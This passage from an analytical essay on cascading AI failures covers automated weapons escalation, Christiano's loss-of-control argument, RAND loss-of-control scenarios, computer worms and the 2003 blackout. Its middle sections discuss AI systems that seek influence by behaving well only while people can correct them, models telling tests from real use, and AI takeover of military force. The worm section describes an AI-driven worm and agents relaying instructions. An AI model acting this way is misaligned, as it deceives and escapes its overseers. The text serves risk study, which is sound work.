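With k = 1.2, the force used after 20 exchanges is 38 times that of the first attack, so a clash that began with ten drones would involve more than 380 in a single reply. With k = 0.8, the force falls to about 1% of the first attack, and the fighting dies out. Like the spread ratio R in a cascade, k determines whether the fighting grows or dies out.

Misjudging the size of an attack can push k above 1. If each side intends to respond with 80% of the force used against it but overestimates each attack by 50%, the actual k is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The fighting then escalates, although it would have died down if both sides had judged the attacks accurately.

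If the two sides have different values of k, whether the exchange grows or shrinks depends on the product of the two values. If one state answers at 1.2 and its rival at 0.7, each full round multiplies the scale of the exchange by 0.84, so one side's restraint can be enough to end it. On Amazon in April 2011, two booksellers' programs instead drove up the price of an out-of-print textbook. According to the biologist Michael Eisen, who tracked the prices, one program set its price at about 0.998 times its competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. The price therefore rose by about 27% a round until, as Altmann and Sauer report, it reached $23.7 million. One of the sellers then stepped in, and no harm was done because nobody had bought the book.

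Like R in a cascade, k does not measure whether anyone has time to intervene. Twenty exchanges at five seconds each take less than two minutes, but at one a day they give leaders nearly three weeks to choose a milder reply. A constant k therefore describes two programs fairly well but two governments poorly.

The model also leaves out two things that could end a real exchange early: swarms run out of drones, and a state may stop once it has what it wanted. Designers can also choose a low k or require a person to approve any reply above a set limit. The model shows that automated escalation is possible, but nobody has measured k for any real pair of weapons.

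### Flight times, panic and error

For nuclear war, the most serious objection is that the pace may depend on how long missiles take to arrive, however fast decisions are made. Altmann and Sauer give a warning time of 10 to 30 minutes for ballistic missiles and several hours for bombers and cruise missiles. A state whose submarines will survive the attack gains little by answering in one second instead of ten minutes, and it loses the chance to find out that the alarm was false. Several Cold War false alarms ended when people used that time to check. Leaders who fear losing their land-based missiles do have a reason to launch on warning, but it comes from where the missiles are based, and faster software does not change that.

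Automation could even give leaders more of the half-hour to think, if software can check a warning against several kinds of sensor in seconds. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre suggests building a system whose only job is to argue that an alarm is false, for example by checking whether someone has loaded a training tape. He would not trust a system to estimate the chance of a surprise attack, because there are no real examples to train or test it on. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the 1980s with a program called VRYAN. Superiors rewarded KGB agents for sending in reports, so the agents sent in worthless ones.

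Machines might also make fewer mistakes than frightened people. The Forge argues that the severity of errors and how many go unnoticed matter more than their total number, and that people supervise machines badly. This is a reasonable concern about escalation, since one unnoticed error may be enough to cause it. But frightened people also make serious errors, so the argument does not show that machines are worse overall.

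There is some evidence that unmanned forces lower k in the model. The Forge reports that in war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. But unmanned forces may also tempt states to take more risks. In February 2018 an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended only after Russia intervened. The Forge attributes the start of the exchange to the use of a drone, since Iran would have been very unlikely to risk a pilot. Israel's wider attack after losing a crewed aircraft also fits Lin-Greenberg's result. People made the decisions at each stage, so the case is little evidence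 of how automated replies would affect a conflict.

Other sceptics doubt that war at machine speed is coming. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that it is ten years away "and it always will be". CNA (2018), a US research organisation, found that common fears about military AI were either ahead of the technology or ignored the larger process through which armies use force. The first criticism is weaker now because the technology has advanced since 2018. The second still applies to planned strikes, in which several people may review a target, but it hardly applies to an automatic defence that fires before anyone can look. Scharre himself thinks large-scale combat might not become too fast for human control for another 30 or 40 years, partly because armies are slow to change. He expects cyber conflict to reach that point much sooner.

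### Where the argument is strongest

Flash war is most plausible where weapons can reach their targets before the defending side can decide how to respond. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds, so a side that takes a minute to decide will be too late to stop it. Saving that minute changes little when a missile is thirty minutes away.

| Type of conflict | What mainly sets the pace | How well the argument applies |
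|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Software, sometimes within seconds | Well, though direct deaths may be few |
| Drone swarms at close range | The speed of decisions | Well, if both sides have them |
| Long-range conventional missiles | About 20 minutes' flight, and hours for a full exchange | Partly |
| Ground invasion | Moving troops, over days or weeks | Poorly |
| Nuclear missiles | 10 to 30 minutes' flight | Poorly, except through a smaller clash |

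Altmann and Sauer similarly limit their claim to cases where both sides have autonomous weapons, because they say it takes two programs to keep the runaway exchange going.

A clash between machines might also destroy a lot of equipment but kill few people. It would cause deaths on a large scale only if it drew governments into a longer war. Scharre doubts that battles between robots would settle much, since wars tend to end only when people have suffered enough to give in. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) similarly argues from history that when evenly matched states fight for survival, the escalation draws in large numbers of people whatever machines they have.

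The main nuclear danger is that a smaller clash could spread. Cyberattacks or drones could disable an early-warning radar or a communications link that a state also needs for its nuclear forces. That state might read the damage as preparation for a first strike and consider launching its own, even with its leaders still making every decision themselves. Ruhl (2022) likewise argues in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* that much of the problem is how these weapons affect the chance of great-power conflict and nuclear war. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could raise this risk even if they couldn't disarm a nuclear state, because the mere possibility of such an attack would make nuclear rivals more nervous and distrustful.

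## Whether a cascade could do permanent damage

Christiano made the best-known argument that the survivors of a cascade might be unable to rebuild. In 2019, he described how a society could lose its ability to recover and not notice until an emergency.

### How dependence could remove the way back

In this argument, firms and governments hand work to automated systems because the systems do it well, but some fail badly. Christiano imagines an automated company that disappears with its money, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. People deal with each failure, but nobody can measure how much danger has built up across all the systems. Reducing it may be expensive, so governments wait for a clear warning. He adds that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

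In Christiano's scenario, people eventually depend on AI systems so heavily that they could not recover if many failed together. They pass this point without any visible change. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come later, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because such a shock would both set off the first failures and weaken people's ability to recover.

War sets off these failures because machine-learning systems are reliable mainly in conditions like those in their training data. Suppose a program that forecasts demand for electricity has learned from ten years of ordinary days. War closes factories and drives two million people into another region, so the forecasts are wrong. The grid's control software relies on them and cuts power to the wrong districts. Another program, which sends out fuel tankers, has no data from a day when half the petrol stations had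 no power, so its orders go wrong too and the repair crews run out of diesel. The war contributes to all these failures, and each failure also moves conditions further from what the programs that still work were trained on. Frightened people then cause more failures. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and costly effort to depend less on the machines.

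This is a good explanation of why failures might bunch together in a crisis, but a much weaker one of why the damage would last. After the war, engineers can retrain the forecasting program or go back to an older one.

### Malfunction and influence-seeking

Whether a cascade could do permanent damage depends on which of two versions of the argument is true. In the first, the AI systems simply malfunction. A broken forecasting program does not resist repair, so any permanent harm has to come from the damage it does before it is fixed.

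In the second version, some of the systems seek influence, which requires no feelings. Training tries out a huge number of variations of a system and keeps the ones that score well. A system that aimed to increase its own control would also score well, because good behaviour earns it more responsibility. It would behave just like a system that does its job while people can still correct it, but would have no reason to once they can't. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but thinks it very plausible that it would do so by default. He gives one reason for hope. Training changes systems gradually, so they may learn to do roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

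Christiano thinks the second version differs from an ordinary accident or war because people would afterwards face powerful systems that they probably could not get rid of. Blackouts and computer worms provide evidence about malfunction, and people have recovered from those. Evidence about influence-seeking has to come from studying how AI models behave. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as described in miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for an irrecoverable loss of control, but that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. This matters because a system would have to recognise the right moment to act in order to wait for it.

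In the comments on Christiano's post, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the incentive. He expected the most influential systems to police each other because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup on the same day, which the world might not recover from but which isn't likely just because it would be so damaging. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these debates, replied that such failures need little coordination, and gave the example of the many Chinese military commanders who became warlords at about the same time in the early twentieth century. An AI system might also act because it expects people to take back control if it waits. Ngo thought this depended on how powerful each system was. Coordinating against the rest would be difficult for systems with about as much power as a company, but fairly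 easy for systems with as much power as a country.

### The dispute over the end state

Carl Shulman, who also writes about risks from advanced AI, objected instead that the post's wording hid how violent the outcome would be, because it could lead readers to think no robot armies were involved. He pointed to a Vox article that described a social breakdown followed by bad advice from persuasive machines. Shulman argued that every effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people could not overcome.

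Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him and that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He also conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he expected people to lose control before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He still expected a quieter failure, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. When they try to respond, they have to work through other automated institutions, which may ignore them too.

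Shulman and Christiano also disagreed about partial failures. Shulman expected that people would either use the fairly trustworthy AI they still had to fix the rest or, if they had lost the power to do that, lose nearly all control. He could imagine one mixed outcome, in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's remain under human control. Christiano thought some failures could remain less complete for a long time, and his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether.

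In both accounts, the damage is permanent because AI systems control the means of force, and broken power stations are at most a trigger. An argument that malfunction alone could do permanent damage therefore needs a different explanation of why nobody could rebuild.

### The evidence each step needs

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki offer a way to check such reasons. They treat the path from a disruption to a permanent outcome as a series of barriers, and ask for separate evidence that each would fail. They also distinguish three permanent outcomes, and an argument has to show something different for each.

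| Outcome | Meaning | What an argument has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No living humans remain | Why no scattered group survives, even where people depend little on modern infrastructure |
| Irreversible collapse | People survive but can never restore the capacities that a viable civilisation needs | Why rebuilding is impossible, which is a stronger claim than that it is slow |
| Permanent disempowerment | People survive, perhaps in comfort, but never regain real influence over their future | Why they can never overrule or replace the systems in charge |

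A cascade would have to be extremely deadly to cause extinction, since even a disaster that killed 99% of the world's people would leave about 80 million alive. Collapse is easier to imagine, but it would be difficult to prove that it was permanent, because a society that had not recovered after fifty years might still recover after sixty.

Buldyrev and colleagues' model of coupled networks supports the claim that failures can spread abruptly. But as the Sienickis point out, it does not establish a path to extinction or to a permanent loss of civilisation.

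The links between failures matter as much as the failures themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that permanent damage requires five failures, each with a 20% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the first failure instead makes each of the other four 50% likely, the chance of all five is 0.2 × 0.5⁴, or 1.25%, about forty times higher. A blackout could have this effect by cutting off the telephones, since repair crews who can't call each other take longer to restore power, which keeps the telephones out for longer.

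The Sienickis also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent:

chance of a permanent outcome = p(1 − Q) + s

Here p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if one happens. The last term, s, covers permanent outcomes without such a catastrophe. For example, people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take any back. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, try to model this kind of slow erosion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that control will be lost gradually rather than all at once. Neither possibility requires a cascade, so evidence for them should not raise estimates of p.

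Q, the chance that people recover from a catastrophe if one happens, can mislead on its own. Suppose that over a century there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that people recover from and a 1% chance of a permanent one. Q is then about 91%. If better safeguards cut those chances to 1% and 0.5%, Q falls to 67%, which looks like a loss of resilience even though the permanent risk has halved.

### The RAND scenarios

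Detailed accounts of how people might lose control of AI are rare. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for them in 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate a cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction and two in disruption of critical infrastructure. The other six covered pandemics, war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and manipulation.

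Stix and colleagues compared the costs of the scenarios with a US government threshold for national emergencies, about $1.4 billion in today's money. They chose a US threshold because most of the scenarios are set in the United States. For example, the first scenario that Kalra and Boudreaux wrote for RAND in 2025 has AI causing electricity blackouts that start there. The location of Kalra and Boudreaux's fourth scenario was unclear, so Stix and colleagues assumed it was also the United States. The 12 scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion, so even the cheapest is about twenty times the threshold.

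These figures help to compare the size of disasters but give little information about permanence. Stix and colleagues wanted to chart severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Few scenarios gave enough detail about persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both. Their chart therefore cannot show a disaster that is severe but short, such as a hurricane that does $100 billion of damage in two days. It also cannot show whether a blackout like the one in the RAND scenario would last a month or be permanent.

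The *Playbook* also describes a broader "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with the wrong goals or a "pure malfunction". Giving systems the right goals would not rule out malfunctions, so the *Playbook* considers it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat. This forecast has the same weakness as Perrow's theory of normal accidents. It also includes threats that people manage to contain at great cost, and it leaves out disempowerment, the outcome Christiano's argument leads to.

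Other RAND work also makes a stronger case that a cascade could cause disruption than that it could do permanent damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures of advanced models could widely disrupt essential services and worsen other weaknesses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise about a robot insurgency. Participants concluded that a successful response depended on preparations made beforehand, particularly sturdier infrastructure, fast analysis of AI and cyber threats, and a detailed plan. Such an exercise can show what informed people would want in an emergency, but not whether their plan would work.

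According to the news site The Sociable, another RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, and judged that AI was unlikely at the time to wipe out humanity on its own. AI could still cause great devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it decision-making power and access to critical systems. None of the three routes is a cascade of failing services, which suggests that researchers looking for ways AI could cause extinction did not consider such a cascade a leading candidate.

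### Expert estimates

Expert estimates of the risk of extinction from AI in general cannot be used as estimates for this pathway, because they also cover pandemics, deliberate takeovers and much else. Neither the Sienickis nor Stix and colleagues put a probability on this pathway. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, draws on a 2019 survey of experts and lists cascading infrastructure failure among the ways AI could make civilisation more fragile. This shows that the idea is taken seriously, but not how likely such a failure is.

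Christiano expected people to avoid catastrophe, and wrote that any precise vision of one is bound to be highly unlikely. The total risk could still be sizeable, since catastrophe might happen in many different ways. Ngo reread the post about a year after his first comments and became less confident in the scenario, because it did not distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why better estimates are hard to get. An insurer who prices storms needs to know how often they occur and how much damage each one does. If a storm comes every five years on average and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. For AI disasters, there is no record of either frequency or damage, and nobody can even list all the events an insurer would need to price.

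Carpenter and colleagues propose having one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and repeating this regularly. The US government already makes insurers do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, it asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind speed. Carpenter and colleagues think such detail would also restrain exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give an implausible scenario a low probability.

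Underwriters' method would probably work better for the early steps of a cascade than for the last one. Underwriters know what buildings in Atlanta are worth and how far radioactive dust travels, but they have no comparable knowledge of how often a ruined civilisation rebuilds.

### The argument from resilience

Many sceptics doubt that society will ever become so dependent on AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that governments should prepare by making society more resilient. They reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in what AI can do. If they are right, a power company would meet new kinds of failure a few at a time, while it still had staff who remembered how to work without AI.

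The Sienickis add that aviation, nuclear power and medicine all developed standards and regulators that made them safer. People also live in many places and depend on technology to different degrees, so a failure that paralyses a large city may hardly affect a farming village with its own well. But the Sienickis caution that past adaptation shows only that improvement is possible, not that it will come in time.

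Slow adoption only partly answers Christiano, because his scenario depends on it. He assumes that AI is already in wide use when the shock comes, and says this becomes less likely the faster AI advances. The outcome depends on how people use the extra years. A power company could keep its control rooms staffed during that time, or it could shut them down. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are setting out a worldview, and they do not try to answer each counterargument.

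Resilience can also run out suddenly. A region might have enough food and clean water for forty days without electricity. If its repair crews can telephone each other, they restore the power in fifteen days, and people endure a hard two weeks. Without telephones, repairing the same equipment takes sixty days, and the shortages cause mass death. Even then, other regions can send food, and people can move back later and rebuild. The harm is much harder to undo if every region fails at once. Variety between countries is therefore one of the best protections against permanent damage, and shared dependence on a few AI models could reduce that variety.

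### What would change minds

Nobody can test for extinction or wait to see whether a collapse is permanent. The Sienickis therefore suggest measuring smaller things, such as how often people notice a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how well essential services recover after a disruption.

The most useful evidence about plain malfunction would be a long drill in which a region switched off its automated systems for several weeks. If its hospitals and water supply kept running, people who fear a permanent collapse should worry less. Sceptics should worry more if the drill failed, especially if it revealed previously unknown dependencies between services. A single region's failure would not show whether the rest of the world could help it.

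Ngo wanted the argument to be more specific. He asked whether AI would need to control armies before a failure became irrecoverable, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. An experiment could test part of the influence-seeking version of the argument by checking whether a model that behaves well under supervision acts against its users once it has reason to believe they can't correct it.

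A long record of successful recoveries would be weaker evidence against the risk of permanent damage than it appears. Sceptics would expect such a record because society is resilient, but it would also follow from Christiano's argument, up to the point where dependence has gone too far. The trend in repair times would be better evidence. If similar failures take longer to repair as automation spreads, society is losing the resilience that sceptics rely on, even if it has recovered every time so far.

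## The record of computer worms

Computer worms are the best-measured example of failures that multiply faster than people can respond. Researchers have followed some outbreaks almost minute by minute, including one that reached a nuclear power plant by accident.

### How a worm grows

A worm finds another computer, gets in through a software flaw or with a stolen password, and starts a copy of itself there. The worm and its copy then repeat these steps. No step requires a person, so how fast a worm spreads depends only on the machines and the network.

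The simplest worms look for targets by trying network addresses at random. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), describe their growth with an equation from the study of infectious disease:

growth rate of i = c × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has already infected, and c is the rate at which one infected computer would find victims if all the others were uninfected. At first 1 − i is close to 1, so growth is proportional to the number already infected and therefore exponential. Once half the vulnerable computers are infected, half of those the worm finds already have it. Near the end almost all of them do, and growth levels off.

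Early luck also affects how far a worm spreads. In 100 simulated outbreaks of one worm, the average share infected after four hours was 55%, but about one outbreak in twenty reached 80% or more. A defence that can handle only the average outbreak will therefore fail fairly often.

### Four outbreaks

| Worm | Machines infected | Doubling time | What ended the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Reportedly up to 6,000 | Perhaps an hour | Repairs by university experts |
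| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 | 37 minutes | A stopping date in the worm's own code |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Congestion, then a shortage of targets |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Unknown, but tens of thousands at one company | No reliable figure | Few machines left within reach |

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the first of these on the evening of 2 November 1988. The figure of 6,000 infected computers comes from the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1989), which qualifies it with "reportedly". It is exactly a tenth of the 60,000 computers then on the Internet, so it is probably a rough estimate. Growing from one infected machine to a few thousand overnight takes eleven or twelve doublings, or about one an hour. The program kept copying itself until the machines had little capacity left for anything else. It did no permanent damage, and most sites were clear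 after two days, but GAO judged that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web-server software in July 2001. Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked it by monitoring a large block of unused Internet addresses, which had little reason to receive traffic (*Code-Red*, 2002). The first version spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses, so new copies mostly retried machines that earlier ones had tried. A week later a second version appeared, in which each copy made its own list. That small change let it infect 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

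The worm stopped spreading at midnight, Universal Time, because it was programmed to stop looking for new machines to infect on the 20th of each month and flood the White House website with traffic instead. Microsoft had published a patch more than three weeks before the main outbreak. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage, the share of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day. It rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August. Many owners probably didn't know they were at risk. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, which suggests that many were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

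Code Red's requests also crashed some printers, modems and routers that the worm could not infect. The usual estimate of its cost, $2.6 billion, comes from a consultancy and includes later strains.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies from the machines it tried to infect, whereas Slammer sent copies of itself as fast as the network could carry them. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, at which one infected machine becomes 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. In practice, the worm's own traffic began to slow it after about three minutes, but it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten.

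Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything. Its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and disabled some of Bank of America's cash machines and data terminals at an emergency-call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites began to block the worm within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

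In their study of Slammer, Moore and colleagues also estimate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. This weakens one argument for diversity in software. Before Slammer, a program installed on 20,000 machines or fewer seemed a poor target because a worm's random probes would seldom hit one of those machines.

NotPetya is less well measured. On 27 June 2017 it spread from an update to a tax program that many companies in Ukraine used. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The worm looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back. It moved through companies' internal networks to their offices abroad, and its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft.

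Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who reconstructed the attack for Wired in 2018, reports that the worm took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank, and cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. According to Greenberg, Maersk's recovery depended on a single surviving copy of the directory that controlled its network. That copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the worm reached it.

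### Slammer at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, had a firewall that would have stopped Slammer, but a consultant had a direct line into the company's network that bypassed it. The worm infected the consultant's server and spread through that line to the company's network and then to the plant. According to the NRC (2003), its traffic overloaded the site's network. The plant lost its Safety Parameter Display System at 4:50 p.m. for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and its process computer at 5:13 p.m. for just over six hours.

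Operators use these two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, as an NRC spokesman told CBS News, but neither formally counts as safety equipment. The plant's control and protection functions kept working. The display system also had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect, according to OODA Loop's (2003) summary of a SecurityFocus report. The NRC requires safety-related systems either to be isolated from other systems or only to send data to them, which should prevent a worm from reaching them.

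Losing the displays was less dangerous because the reactor had been out of service for almost a year, after workers found a hole in its lid. It would have been much worse during an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators already struggled to tell what was happening.

Slammer had infected nearly all its targets by about 12:40 that morning, Ohio time, sixteen hours before the display failed, so speed does not explain why the worm got so far. Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. The NRC had also warned plants in February 2002 about connections that bypass their defences. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with that warning but never told the plant's engineers what they had done.

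### How fast defences had to act

*Internet Quarantine* examines what it would take to contain a worm. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending ten probes a second. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in at least 95% of runs, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

They compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks traffic from each infected machine once someone has identified it. Content filtering recognises the worm itself and blocks every copy, even from machines that nobody has identified. If every computer on the Internet took part, blacklisting had to work within 20 minutes, but filtering could take up to two hours.

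The 20-minute limit follows from the branching model. At ten probes a second, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes, so blocking it sooner keeps R below 1. Early in Slammer's spread, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 14 seconds. The model also predicts a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the 8.5 seconds that researchers measured.

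Filtering also has to start very quickly against more aggressive worms. To hold infections to 10% against a worm sending 100 probes a second, filtering had to start within 18 minutes and blacklisting within three. Against a worm sending 1,000 probes a second, filtering had to start within about two minutes.

These figures assume that everyone takes part. More realistic simulations gave worse results:

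- When 75% of customer networks filtered the Code Red worm within two hours, it still reached over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day.
- When the 40 best-connected Internet providers did the filtering instead, infections stayed below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.
- Against a worm ten times as fast, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, and the worm kept spreading through the rest.

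Where a defence sits can therefore matter more than how many organisations adopt it. A hundred providers did better than several thousand customer networks.

The simulations somewhat overstate how quickly defenders had to respond to the real Code Red, since their settings imply that the worm doubled about every 14 minutes instead of every 37. But they also make containment look easier by assuming that a filter recognises every copy of the worm. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that kept changing its content could make filtering only as effective as blacklisting.

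### Worms in 2025 and 2026

More recent worms have spread through the tools programmers use. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, a public store of reusable JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's login keys and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the packages. A second version of the worm appeared in November, and the security company Wiz found stolen data in more than 25,000 online code folders.

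Shai-Hulud spread through packages that developers downloaded from people they already trusted, so it did not need to search random addresses. Each step still usually began with someone installing or updating a package, though many projects now automate this. Giving that task to an AI agent would remove another chance for a person to notice something odd.

In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built a worm that uses an AI model to choose how to attack each machine. It runs the model on the computers it has taken over, so an AI company cannot stop it by closing an account. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), the worm reached an average of 20.4 machines in seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33. It also found and fixed a fault in its own code that had made some copies crash.

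This was a laboratory test on machines with known weaknesses. Trevor Horwitz, TrustNet's security chief, says in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that real company networks are messier and would be harder for such a worm to cross. He thinks it is far from certain that a similar worm will appear outside a laboratory soon, and he expects attackers to use AI for separate parts of an attack first.

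### How far the comparison holds

Code Red and Slammer each infected computers that shared a weakness, as AI systems that run on the same model do. AI could be easier to repair, though. After Code Red, hundreds of thousands of owners each had to fix their own machine, but a company that hosts an AI model can replace it for all its customers at once. This advantage disappears if customers run their own copies, or if nobody has noticed the weakness.

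A failure could spread as fast as a computer worm only where machines act on each other's output without waiting for a person. If a person must approve each step, it can spread only as fast as people approve the steps, although automation bias may lead most people to approve.

The damage to bystanders may be the most useful part of the comparison. Slammer's author had no obvious reason to disable monitoring at an idle nuclear plant, and Rosneft was an unlikely target for the Russian military. The damage spread through connections the victims had made for ordinary business reasons, and some victims didn't know about those connections. An AI failure could spread the same way just as easily.

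The comparison is weaker on why the failure spreads. Somebody designed each worm to spread, and somebody fixed the mistake that had limited the first Code Red. Nobody does this for an accidental error, so most errors should have a much lower R than a successful worm. Successful worms are also a biased sample, because researchers study the unsuccessful ones less. But an attacker could remove much of this difference by designing an input to spread between AI systems. Much of the harm in the worm outbreaks was also accidental, since Slammer did its damage by sending too much traffic.

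An even bigger difference is that worms copy themselves. Every copy of Slammer could do everything the original did, so the fifteenth generation was as infectious as the first. A wrong decision usually doesn't reproduce itself this way. In the invented example of the satellite clock, the substations that received the false time did not broadcast false times themselves. The error could also have stopped at any link where the next system had a battery or a second source of information.

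Some cascades, such as blackouts, can continue without copying. Their speed and reach depend on how the affected systems are connected, so a worm's doubling time is a poor guide to either. AI agents that act on each other's messages are more like worms, because a message can include an instruction to pass it on. Researchers have tested this in laboratories. The Toronto worm also shows that copies can keep spreading even when they behave differently from one another.

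Worm outbreaks are good evidence that failures can spread and that people can fail to stop them in time, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a failure would do. They did not kill people in large numbers or cause damage that outlasted the repairs. Restarting a computer removed Code Red or Slammer from it, and Maersk was running again within weeks, whereas the deaths caused by a missile hitting an airliner cannot be undone. Worms may therefore understate the harm a wrong decision does. They may also overstate how easily it spreads.

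The closest parallel to many AI failures is how NotPetya began. A single supplier sent out an update, and its customers installed it because they trusted the supplier. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could reach its users the same way, without copying itself.

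## The record of outages in power, finance and computing

Blackouts and market crashes, unlike computer worms, spread without copying themselves. Investigators have reconstructed several of these failures almost second by second, so it is possible to separate what the automated systems did from what people did.

### North America, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company.

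At 14:14, the program that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room froze while processing one. Correct data kept arriving, but operators were no longer alerted to changes, and the software did not warn them that its alarms had failed. At 14:41 the server running the program crashed. A backup server automatically took over the frozen program and crashed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the first server at 15:08. This did not restore the alarms, but the staff's checks showed every process running, so they assumed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked.

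Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was carrying only 44% of it. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring grid companies, the regional coordinator and a nuclear plant phoned the control room with relevant information, but the operators did not recognise the problem from these calls because their screens showed no alarms. An operator told the computer staff about the alarm failure at 15:42, 88 minutes after the program froze. They discussed a full restart but decided against it because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was already in danger.

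The failure moved slowly enough for people to follow until 16:05:57, when a relay disconnected Sammis–Star, a major line, even though the line had no short circuit. The relay had measured high current and low voltage, which usually indicate a short circuit further along, and its fixed rule could not distinguish a short circuit from a very heavy load. More lines then tripped in quick succession. Between 16:10:36 and 16:10:39, lines failed across Michigan, and Ohio separated from Pennsylvania. By 16:12 much of the north-east had broken up into electrical islands.

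The relays protected equipment that would have taken far longer to replace than to restart. But each relay was set to protect only one piece of the grid, and together they broke the grid into disconnected parts. The inquiry estimated that the blackout might not have happened if operators had cut off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped. That is about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut off that demand but didn't know they needed to.

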